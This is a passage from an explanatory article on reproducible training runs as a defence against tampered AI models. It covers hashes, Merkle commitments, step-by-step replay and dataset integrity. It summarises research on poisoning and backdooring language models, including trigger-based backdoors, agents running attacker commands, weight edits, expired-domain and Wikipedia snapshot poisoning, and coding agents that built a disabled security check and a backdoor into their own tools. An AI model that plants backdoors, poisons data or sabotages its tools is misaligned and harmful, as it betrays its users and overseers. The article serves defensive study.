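# Reproducible machine-learning pipelines as a security property: training data integrity and verifiable model updates

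## What it means to reproduce a training run, and why that can expose tampering

A machine-learning model is a list of numbers, called weights, often billions of them. To train the model, a program reads a large dataset in small portions, called batches, and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model's outputs improve a little. Reproducing a training run means repeating it with the same data, code and settings and getting the same final weights.

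Repeating a training run is useful for security as well as for science. Someone who downloads a model cannot tell by reading its weights whether an intruder added documents to the training data or edited the weights after training ended. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that this leaves only a procedural audit, which checks that the claimed inputs yield the claimed output. The trainer is the party that ran the training and makes these claims, and the auditor is the party that checks them.

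### Reproducible builds

The idea comes from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which other people can review. A compiler and other tools then turn the source into the file that a computer runs, a process called a build. Almost everyone downloads the finished file instead of building it themselves. Reviewing the source therefore protects users only if their file really came from that source, and an attacker who controls the build machine can insert malicious code without changing the source. This happened to the software company SolarWinds. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes how attackers inserted malicious code into its Orion product at build time, and how the severe data breach that followed, which came to light in December 2020, reached several branches of the US government.

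Lamb and Zacchiroli call a build reproducible if, for a given version of the source and of everything the build depends on, every build gives bit-for-bit identical files, whatever the environment. Dietrich (2026), in *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds*, writes the rule as a formula:

if source₁ = source₂, then build₁(source₁) = build₂(source₂)

A reproducible build always produces the same files from the same source. This helps security because two people who get different files from the same source know that something interfered with one of the builds.

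Strangers can run this check without trusting each other. Each one compiles the same source and publishes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the resulting file. A user computes the hash of the vendor's copy and refuses to run it if the hash differs from the published ones. An attacker must therefore corrupt the other builders as well as the vendor. Lamb and Zacchiroli point out that if users trust the majority, the attacker must take over at least half of the builders. Debian, a large free operating system, supports such comparisons with a small file for each package that lists the exact source version, the versions of all the build tools and the hashes of the output. A builder can sign that file, and anyone else can use it to recreate the environment and repeat the build.

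The check trusts whatever the builders agree to treat as the source, so it misses tampering that is already there. In 2024 a backdoor was discovered in xz, a widely used compression tool. Debian's rebuilds had missed it because they used the project's release archive as their source, and the archive already contained the malicious code. Rebuilds would also miss a compromised compiler if every builder used it.

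In *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) asked 17 experts in supply-chain security to rate the utility and cost of 33 safeguards from 1 to 5. Ten (58.8%) gave reproducible builds the top mark for utility, and twelve (70.6%) rated their cost at 4 or 5. The averages were 4.2 for utility and 4.1 for cost, making reproducible builds much worse value for money than cheap safeguards such as protecting the main code branch. The sample was small, and the experts were judging software builds, which cost far less to repeat than the training of a large model.

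Debian has since shown that a large project can make its builds reproducible, though slowly. The work began in 2014, and by 2021 over 95% of Debian's more than 30,000 packages could build reproducibly. In May 2026 the release team announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages" (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*) and began to block new packages that fail the test. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* put the rate for the coming release at over 98%. In a follow-up message, Gevers (2026) allowed for exceptions and distinguished two kinds of test. One is a stress test that deliberately varies the build environment. The other tries to recreate the exact files that Debian ships, and Gevers considers it the one that matters to users. Auditing a trained model is like the second test, because the auditor has to account for one particular file.

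### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

Every scheme for checking a training run uses the same few cryptographic tools, including the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two parties can therefore check whether they have the same terabytes of data by comparing 32-byte hashes.

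To sign a file digitally, the signer uses a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature establishes that whoever controls the private key approved this exact file, but not whether the file is any good.

A commitment fixes a choice before its author reveals it. The trainer takes the data x, adds a long random number r, and publishes H(r, x), where H is the hash function. Later the trainer can give r and x to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. The trainer cannot swap in other data, because that would require a second input with the same hash. The random number keeps outsiders from learning anything about x in the meantime. If the trainer hashed x alone, anyone who guessed x could confirm it by hashing the guess and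 comparing the results.

A Merkle tree extends this to many files at once. Suppose a dataset has four files, A, B, C and D. The trainer hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the pair of pairs:

```
              root = H(hAB, hCD)
             /                  \
    hAB = H(hA, hB)       hCD = H(hC, hD)
      /        \            /        \
 hA = H(A)  hB = H(B)  hC = H(C)  hD = H(D)
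```

The trainer publishes only the root. To prove later that C belongs to the dataset, the trainer gives the auditor C, hD and hAB. The auditor hashes C to get hC, combines it with hD to get hCD, combines hAB with that, and checks that the result equals the published root. The other three files stay private. The proof also stays short as the dataset grows, because each doubling of the number of files adds one hash, so a proof for about a million files takes 20 hashes. A plain tree of this sort offers no equally short proof that a file is absent, which is often what an auditor worried about poisoned data wants to know.

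### A run as a chain of steps

A training run looks much less like a compilation than it is. Write wₜ for the weights after step t, and oₜ for the optimizer state, meaning the running averages and similar values that the update rule carries from one step to the next. Let Bₜ be the next batch of data and rₜ the random numbers drawn during the step. Then

(wₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = F(wₜ, oₜ, Bₜ, rₜ)

where F stands for the training code and its settings, as a particular machine executes them. Inside F the program runs the model on the batch, measures the error, works out for each weight which direction would reduce the error (the gradient), and applies the update rule.

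A replay fails without the optimizer state, which is easy to forget. For example, momentum, a common update rule, keeps a running value m for each weight. At each step it multiplies m by 0.9, adds the gradient, and then subtracts 0.01 times the new m from the weight. If the weight is 1.00 and the batch gives a gradient of 2, the weight moves to 0.98 when m starts at 0, but to 0.935 when m starts at 5. To continue a run exactly, an auditor needs the whole training state: the weights, the optimizer values, the position in the data and the state of the random number generators.

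A full run applies F repeatedly, starting from the initial state. If two runs begin in the same state, read the same batches in the same order, draw the same random numbers and do the same arithmetic, they agree after the first step and therefore after every later step, so their final weights and hashes are identical. These conditions are extensive. Besides the code, data and settings, Hatta's list of what determines a model's weights includes the random numbers actually drawn, every layer of the software and the hardware itself, down to the model of GPU (the parallel processor on which most training runs) and the links between GPUs.

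In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) built a 1.61-billion-parameter language model around this chain. Their company, Gensyn, released the training data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every hundredth step. For every step, it also published a hash of the batches, weights, optimizer values and gradients. An auditor can repeat any one step on an ordinary computer and compare hashes. Auditors can check the whole run by dividing the steps among themselves, so no one has to repeat all of it.

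A matching replay proves that the declared recipe yields exactly these weights. Donaghy and colleagues go slightly further when they write that the final hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared", since a trainer might in principle have reached the same file by another route. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to use the model, because a file identical to one produced by honest training behaves identically. It matters more to a regulator who wants to know everything the trainer did, including experiments that left no trace in the final weights.

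### Three meanings of "reproducible"

People use the word for at least three properties, and arguments about whether training is reproducible often mix them up.

A deterministic computation gives the same bits every time it runs on the same machine with the same software. Most machine-learning frameworks have a mode that provides this. A bitwise reproducible computation also gives the same bits on different hardware, such as two models of GPU. A run can be deterministic without being bitwise reproducible, because computers round after each addition and different chips add long sums in different orders. If a run is only deterministic, an auditor needs the trainer's kind of machine and software to check it. Bitwise reproducibility removes the need for matching hardware, so a laptop can check a step that a cluster computed, as in OPEN-1B.

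In the looser scientific sense, researchers usually count a result as reproduced when a second run reaches similar accuracy or supports the same conclusion. The Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 sets a similar standard which, as Hatta explains, asks for enough information about the data to let a skilled person build a "substantially equivalent" system. That may be sensible for openness, since trainers often cannot legally redistribute their data, but it is of little use against an attacker. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples can introduce a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Two models could therefore get the same scores on every ordinary test while only one of them reacts to the trigger.

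### Four levels of assurance

A user who receives a model can ask for progressively stronger evidence about where it came from:

1. The file is unaltered: its hash matches the one the trainer published.
2. Its source is known: a valid signature links that hash to the trainer's key.
3. Its claimed recipe is on record: a signed statement, known as provenance, names the data, the code and the system that ran them.
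4. Someone else has re-run the recipe and obtained the same hash.

An attack on an AI library in December 2024 shows how much the last two can differ. Several releases of ultralytics, a Python package for image-recognition models, contained a hidden cryptocurrency miner. PyPI (2024) reported that the package index's provenance records showed the first malicious releases coming from the project's own automated publishing workflow, with no stolen upload password involved. The records were accurate even though the package was malicious. The attackers had targeted a cache that the workflow used during the build. The provenance records helped investigators narrow their search to the source and the build, but they did not reveal the miner. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the injected code never appeared in the public source repository, and TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised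 in supply chain attack* describes how a developer discovered it by comparing the package with that repository.

That comparison was feasible because a Python package consists largely of readable text. Weights are not readable in this way, so an auditor has to either retrain the model or rely on a record of its training. Aguirre and Millet chose the record in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024). They observed that publishing code and data does not prove that a given set of weights came from them, and assumed that retraining could not settle the matter because repeated runs give different weights and cost too much. Their prototype uses a security chip to measure the software on the training machine and bind the inputs to the resulting weights in a certificate. It covered only fine-tuning, the short further training of an existing model. OPEN-1B undercuts the objection that repeated runs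 give different weights, at least for a model of its size. Cost is still an obstacle, and for many large models a trustworthy record may be all that an outsider can get.

A recorded recipe can also stop working. Nanni and colleagues, in a study that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised, tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the distributor F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. Only 83% still built, and most of the failures happened because a dependency had disappeared. Of the versions that built, 94% still matched bit for bit.

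### Why a mismatch is ambiguous

Matching hashes give the auditor a clear answer. Lamb and Zacchiroli give two possible explanations for a mismatch, which are that the build was never reproducible or that someone tampered with a build machine, and a third is that someone made a mistake. Dietrich looked at 28 popular Java packages whose independent rebuilds used different source from the original and found mostly innocent causes. In one, the two builds had written the same version identifier at different lengths. In another, a code-generating tool ordered its output differently from one build to the next. In three packages, the builders had apparently picked different versions of the source.

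Such differences are common. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich and White (2026) studied 12,180 popular Python releases with two automated rebuilding tools. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published packages. Suppose one package in a thousand is compromised and a compromised package never matches. If 80% of honest rebuilds also fail to match, only about one mismatch in 800 is due to tampering, and nobody will investigate them all. If 2% of honest rebuilds fail, about one mismatch in 21 is due to tampering, and if none fail, every mismatch is.

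For ordinary software, an auditor can partly work around inexact rebuilds by using a tool that ignores differences that do not affect what a program does. Dietrich and White used such a tool to show that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source were equivalent to the originals. Differences in model weights cannot be sorted this way. Rounding noise changes the last digits of a few numbers, later steps build on the changed values, and the two sets of weights end up differing throughout, so the auditor cannot tell which differences matter. If the auditor accepts any result that is close enough, an attacker can make changes within that tolerance. If honest runs match exactly, a single differing bit is evidence that the inputs, the software or the weights are not what the trainer declared, or that the auditor has made a mistake. With a hash for every step, the auditor can also find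 the first step at which the two runs differ and start investigating there.

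## What an attacker can change, and which changes a re-run would reveal

An auditor who repeats a training run starts from the dataset hash, code version and settings that the trainer declared. If someone altered the data on the training machines after that declaration, the auditor's run uses the original data and produces different weights, which reveals the tampering. If someone altered the data before the declaration, the auditor downloads the altered version and the weights match. At every stage of the pipeline, whether a re-run reveals a change depends in most cases on whether the change was made before or after the declaration.

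In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on secretly modified models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list four kinds of attacker: nation-states, insiders of any rank up to chief executive, terrorist organisations, and AI agents whose goals have drifted from their developers' intentions. They think nation-states are the most likely. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware or from stealing the weights.

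For an audit, an attacker's access matters more than their motive. Outsiders can publish web pages that a trainer will later collect. Suppliers provide data, libraries and chips, and a cloud host controls the machines. Employees and AI agents with permission to edit files and launch jobs can reach most stages of the pipeline. The trainer can change anything and also writes the declaration, so the table lists only the other attackers.

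| Stage | Who could change it, besides the trainer | Would an honest re-run from the declared inputs expose the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Outsiders, data suppliers, employees, AI agents | No, if the poison was already in the declared data. Yes, if someone altered the trainer's copy later. |
| Preprocessing (filtering, removing duplicates, splitting text into tokens) | Tool suppliers, employees, AI agents | Yes, if the re-run starts from the raw data. No, if it starts from the processed files. |
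| Data order and random seeds | Cloud host, employees, AI agents | Yes, if the run departed from the declared values. No, if the attacker chose those values. |
| Training code and libraries | Library suppliers and anyone who breaks into their accounts, cloud host, employees, AI agents | Yes, if the change existed only on the training machines. No, if it is in the declared version. |
| Hardware and firmware | Manufacturers, cloud host, intruders | Yes, if it affected the weights and the auditor's machine does not share the fault. |
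| Saved checkpoints | Cloud host, employees, AI agents | Yes, if the re-run starts before the altered checkpoint. No, if it starts from it. |
| Post-training | Data contractors, employees, AI agents, sometimes users | Yes, if the declared recipe covers this stage and the change is not part of it. |
| Released file | Download sites, outsiders who republish it, employees, AI agents | Yes. If the change came after the trainer published a hash, comparing hashes is enough. |

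The table assumes that honest runs match bit for bit.

### Poisoned source data

Language models are first pretrained on text collected mostly from the public web. An attacker can poison that text without infiltrating the company that trains the model, although Banerjee and Aarne add that the attacker cannot be sure the poisoned text will get through the company's filters. They cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was later trained on that text, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails.

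Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

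Souly and colleagues tested a simple backdoor meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured its effect with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore hardly grows with model size, at least up to 13 billion parameters.

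The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

However, it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether such a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

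Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied that question with a more dangerous behaviour, running a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger is present. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the smallest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. With the other kind, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

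One success in 32 is a lenient measure, and 0.1% of this dataset is 100 million tokens, over 200 times the poison in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the 4-billion-parameter model still occasionally ran the command when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

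### Preprocessing, seeds and code

Between collection and training, programs filter the text, remove duplicates and convert it to tokens. An altered filter could let poisoned text through or remove a subject from the data. An auditor who starts from the finished token files does not run the filter, so they cannot detect the change. Web pages can also change after a dataset's curators have listed them, so an auditor may need the trainer's saved copy. Data order and random seeds are easier to overlook, because an attacker who controls them can influence a model without changing any documents.

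Whether a re-run reveals a code change depends on where the attacker made it, and location also mattered in the SolarWinds and xz attacks. A re-run exposes a line added only on the training cluster. If the malicious line is in the declared repository, the re-run executes it too, although a reviewer can at least read it. A re-run also reproduces the effects of a compromised compiler if the auditor uses the same compiler.

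Some attacks on libraries do not change the model's weights. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reported that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents stole login credentials for cloud and software-build services as soon as Python started. Re-running a training job would not reveal the theft, but it could reveal tampering if the attackers then used the credentials to alter a checkpoint or the training data.

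AI agents can also pass on a flaw that nobody inside the company intended. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* describes a 2026 experiment in which coding agents improved their own tools using benchmark tasks that an attacker had poisoned. Agents running on both of the models tested built two types of flaw, a disabled security check and a backdoor, into the tool they used for writing code. Most of the other types failed earlier in the process. In one case the agent proposed a safe version of the tool, and in others the model already wrote the flawed code without any poisoning. If such an agent maintains a training repository, its flaw becomes part of the declared code and every re-run will include it.

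### Hardware and firmware

Training code runs on top of graphics drivers, the operating system and firmware (the low-level software built into a device). In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium warned that tampering at these levels could bias an AI model. According to its report, as covered by Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, a compromised machine might, for example, make a coding model choose an unsafe library or weaken the checks that protect internet connections.

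An attack on a machine that runs a finished model can alter the weights in memory and leave the file on disk untouched. The file then has the correct hash and a re-run of training matches it, but users still get the attacker's version.

Attackers can also target the training machines. Eclypsium's *Securing supply chains for GenAI models and hardware* describes vulnerabilities in the management controller of NVIDIA's DGX servers, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. An attacker who planted a backdoor there could control all the software and training data on the server. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

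If tampered hardware changes the weights, a re-run on sound hardware will reveal the change. With determinism alone, an auditor has to use the trainer's kind of machine, which may have the same compromised firmware. Bitwise reproducibility across hardware is more secure because the auditor can use another manufacturer's chip, and an attacker would then have to make both chips produce the same wrong weights to avoid detection.

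### Checkpoints, post-training and the released file

Long training runs stop and restart, and each restart loads a saved checkpoint. An attacker who alters that checkpoint changes every later step. A re-run from the previous checkpoint exposes the change, because it produces the original checkpoint rather than the altered one. An auditor who starts from the altered checkpoint will miss the change, because every later step will match.

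Post-training data is mostly private, so Banerjee and Aarne think that poisoning it usually requires an insider. The one exception they mention is that some companies train on users' ratings, which outsiders can manipulate. Many people also adapt open models themselves, using datasets and checkpoints from strangers. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

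Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two open models and tested them in three coding tools in *Kerkoporta*, a study that shares three authors with that article. The triggered actions threatened the secrecy, integrity or availability of the user's system, and the attack worked in up to 96.2% of trials. Some of the backdoored models scored higher than the clean originals on standard benchmarks, so a user who chose by those scores would have picked a backdoored model.

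In this scenario the attacker is the trainer, and nobody can re-run a recipe the trainer never published. Requiring a reproducible recipe would make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to publish either the poisoned examples, where others could find them, or a clean recipe that does not produce the released weights.

An attacker can also edit the finished model file directly. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), changing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a hidden trigger. The technique needs no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026).

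Five months earlier, Banerjee and Aarne ranked direct edits to the weights as a low priority because such edits are easy to detect. Their examples were crude, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise. They worried more about an attacker replacing the whole file with a model trained elsewhere. Microsoft's edit is much smaller than either of those, but the company found that advanced AI agents could spot the abnormal weights.

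Changing a single weight changes a model's hash, so comparing hashes reveals an edit regardless of anyone's skill at spotting it. The comparison fails only if the attacker edited the weights before the trainer computed the published hash. A re-run reveals that edit too, because no step of the declared training produces the edited values.

### Why not examine the weights instead?

Inspecting a finished model is not a reliable substitute for repeating its training, though it would take much less compute. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that backdoors are hard to detect because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Syros and colleagues add that no established procedure can certify a downloaded checkpoint as free of backdoors.

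The theoretical difficulty goes back to Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, who proved that some backdoors are impossible to find in any reasonable amount of time. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. Honest training yields a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1 for each application. The dishonest company delivers a classifier g instead and keeps a secret key k. With the key it can turn any application x into a very similar one, x′, such that

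g(x′) = −g(x)

It could then sell customers a small change to their application that turns a refusal into an approval. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell g from h appreciably better than by guessing. They proved two results, which differ in what the bank may look at:

- **The bank can only submit inputs and read the answers.** The company can then plant an undetectable backdoor in any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.
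- **The bank also has the weights, the architecture and the training data.** Here the proof covers only two simple designs. One, called random Fourier features, passes each input through a fixed layer of random numbers and trains a linear classifier on the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. Each proof also assumes that a particular mathematical problem is too hard to solve efficiently. For random Fourier features it is a problem about lattices, of the kind on which some modern cryptography relies.

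Neither result settles the question for a large language model with public weights, because the first does not apply to someone who can inspect the weights and the second does not cover networks with many trained layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left other popular training methods as an open question.

Later work has only partly extended the second result. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the first of the two designs with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests could not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones. That makes the attack look practical, though passing a set of tests is much weaker evidence than a proof. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theorem to any training method, including those for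 language models, but only if the trainer then obfuscates the model by running a program that scrambles its inner workings, which ordinary training does not include.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor cannot have the protection of a cryptographic key if it enters a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The attacker's training procedure must be able to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which are hard to get before anyone has noticed the backdoor. The theorem is about working out the rule and does not provide a way to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

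For today's language models, then, the argument for checking the process rests more on the lack of a reliable detector than on the impossibility theorem. An auditor who re-runs the training does not need to know what a backdoor looks like. But a re-run does not automatically defeat Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, in which the company leaves the algorithm and data unaltered and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who reuses those numbers will reproduce the backdoor, so someone other than the company has to supply them or confirm that they are random.

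Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that verified training suits a client who already knows which recipe to run and is only buying computing power. If the company designs the recipe too, the client must still trust the design, even with proof that the company followed it.

### When the declared data is the problem

The main limit of reproducibility as a defence is that an exact re-run also reproduces any poisoning already in the training data. If an auditor exactly repeated Souly and colleagues' largest run, with its 250 poisoned documents, the weights would match and the model would still produce gibberish after the trigger. Any record of how a model was made has a similar limit. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that signatures, hashes and similar records improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

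The trainer therefore has to examine the data as well, which is difficult when the poison makes up about one token in 620,000, as it did in the 13-billion-parameter run. Automated screening does not fully solve this. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass a screen and still make a small model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers did not want.

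Reproducibility becomes useful again once someone suspects a problem. If the trainer has published a commitment to the dataset, it cannot delete the poisoned documents and deny that they were there. Investigators can search the exact data that the model was trained on, remove the suspect documents and train again with everything else unchanged. If the bad behaviour disappears, they have good evidence that those documents caused it. If the trainer saved full training states during the run, investigators can restart from the last one saved before training reached the first suspect document, instead of repeating the whole run.

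## Fixing the training data and its order

An auditor repeating a training run needs the same data as the trainer, byte for byte. Many datasets make this difficult because the publisher distributes only a list of web addresses, and each user must download the files. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million image addresses, each with a caption. Publishers do this because storing the images would be expensive and sharing them could infringe copyright or privacy. But websites change after the list is compiled, so two people who use the same list can get different data.

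### How attackers can exploit the delay

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could exploit this by buying expired domain names and putting new images at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are in the published list, but can pick images whose captions already suit the attack.

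To test this, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter classify a picture as explicit worked more than 90% of the time. They also bought expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested the missing images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had used the attack before them.

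Distributing complete files prevents this attack but does not prevent another. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of all its articles, and the snapshot software copies them in a predictable order. An attacker can usually predict to within half an hour when the software will reach a given article, and vandalise the article just beforehand. Editors may undo the damage minutes later, but it remains in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as account bans. They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that trusted editors can correct it.

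Hashing a snapshot does not help if it already contains vandalism or poisoned reader comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) detects comments on 3.4% of a large sample of crawled web pages and examines them as a route for poisoning.

### What hashes fix and what they cost

A publisher can protect users from later changes by hashing each file when compiling the list and including the hash next to the file's address. The user's download program then hashes each downloaded file and discards it if the hashes differ. Someone who buys an expired domain can still remove images from the dataset, but cannot replace them.

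After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they recorded. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper came without hashes. Two older face datasets included hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

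Exact hashes also reject harmless changes, such as a website compressing its pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, and downloaded it again in 2023. They found 2.9 million images still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a user who required a match would lose two thirds of the dataset. The other 1.8 million online images had changed, probably through innocent edits, since the researchers had found no attack on this dataset. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to have the same perceptual hash as the original.

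An audit fails if images are missing, because the run will not produce the same weights. Someone training a new model might tolerate losing two thirds of them. An auditor can use a hash to identify the right file but cannot recover a lost file from it, so the trainer has to keep the files themselves. Gensyn did this for OPEN-1B and published the whole dataset of about 450 billion tokens.

### From raw files to tokens

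The trainer's programs filter the raw files, remove duplicates, convert the text to tokens and pack the tokens into sequences of equal length. If the trainer hashes the result of each stage, an auditor can check one stage at a time by running the declared program on the recorded input and comparing the hash of the output with the trainer's.

| Stage | What the trainer should hash | What could still make a re-run differ |
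|---|---|---|
| Raw files | Every file as it arrived | Nothing, if the trainer kept the files |
| Filtering | The code, the settings, any model that scores documents, and the list of documents kept | Rounding in the model's scores |
| Removing duplicates | The code, settings and random seeds, and the list of documents kept | Processing order, which can decide which copy survives |
| Tokenization | The vocabulary, the splitting rules, the software version and the token files | Another version that splits some text differently |
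| Packing | The separator, piece length, ordering rule and seed, and the finished batches | Any earlier difference, because it shifts all the tokens after it |

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, found that existing pipelines do not make the step from raw data to training set fully verifiable. They describe a similar difficulty with photographs. Some cameras sign each picture, but cropping or resizing it breaks the link to the signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then everyone has to trust the software. An auditor with the original picture and the exact editing program can repeat the crop instead.

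Filters that use a model are harder to repeat. Web text makes up 80% of OPEN-1B's data, and the publishers of both web sources used trained classifiers to select it. From one of those sources, FineWeb-Edu, Donaghy and colleagues kept only documents with an educational score of at least 3, about a quarter of the total. If rounding gives a document a score of 3.0000001 on one GPU and 2.9999999 on another, only the first machine keeps it. Every later token then shifts position, which changes every later batch, and the final weights do not match.

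The trainer can avoid this by using a classifier that gives identical scores on every machine, or by publishing the scores for the auditor to use. With published scores, the auditor can recompute a sample and accept tiny differences, but a dishonest trainer could then choose which borderline documents to include. The classifier might also have a backdoor that lets through any document containing a certain phrase. The declaration should therefore include the classifier's weights and, ideally, how it was trained.

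For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues combined four public datasets, relied on the publishers' filtering and removal of duplicates, and added three simple filters. An audit can establish that the model was trained on those published files, but not that FineWeb-Edu's publishers ran the filter they describe.

### Proving that a document was in the dataset

Publishers split large datasets into files called shards. A Merkle tree can follow the same division, with one tree for the documents in each shard and another that joins the shard roots into a single dataset root. Take a dataset of 1,000 shards with 300,000 documents each, which is close to the size of OPEN-1B's. To prove that it contains a particular document, the trainer supplies the document and 29 hashes:

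```
H(document)  + 19 neighbouring hashes  →  shard root
shard root   + 10 neighbouring hashes  →  dataset root
```

The 29 hashes take up 928 bytes, however long the documents are. Separate shard roots also let a machine check each shard as it loads it for training. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, describes a similar system that hashes large files in chunks, so that a trainer can check the data in parallel or as it streams in.

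Proving that a document is absent takes more work. The trainer can sort the documents by hash before building the tree. If a suspect document's hash begins with 5b, the trainer reveals two adjacent entries whose hashes begin with 5a and 5d, showing the auditor that nothing lies between them. This works only if the whole tree is sorted. A dishonest trainer could place the suspect document out of order elsewhere in the tree, so someone has to check the order of every entry or obtain a proof of it.

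Even a sound proof of absence covers only one exact sequence of bytes. If an attacker adds a comma to a poisoned document, its hash changes, and the trainer can truthfully prove that the original version is absent. An auditor usually wants to know whether the dataset contains anything similar to the suspect document, which requires searching the text. If the text is private, the search needs the cryptographic methods that a later section describes.

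A document's presence in the dataset does not prove that the model was trained on it, either. OPEN-1B's training stopped after 400 billion of the 450 billion tokens, so it never used about a ninth of the published data. The order of the data determined which documents were left out.

### How OPEN-1B fixes the order

Ordinary data-loading software can repeat an order if nothing about the machines changes. If the number of GPUs changes, the batches usually change too, because each GPU shuffles and reads its own share. An auditor with one GPU therefore cannot easily recreate the batches of a cluster with 48. Donaghy and colleagues solved this by defining one sequence for the whole run before dividing the work:

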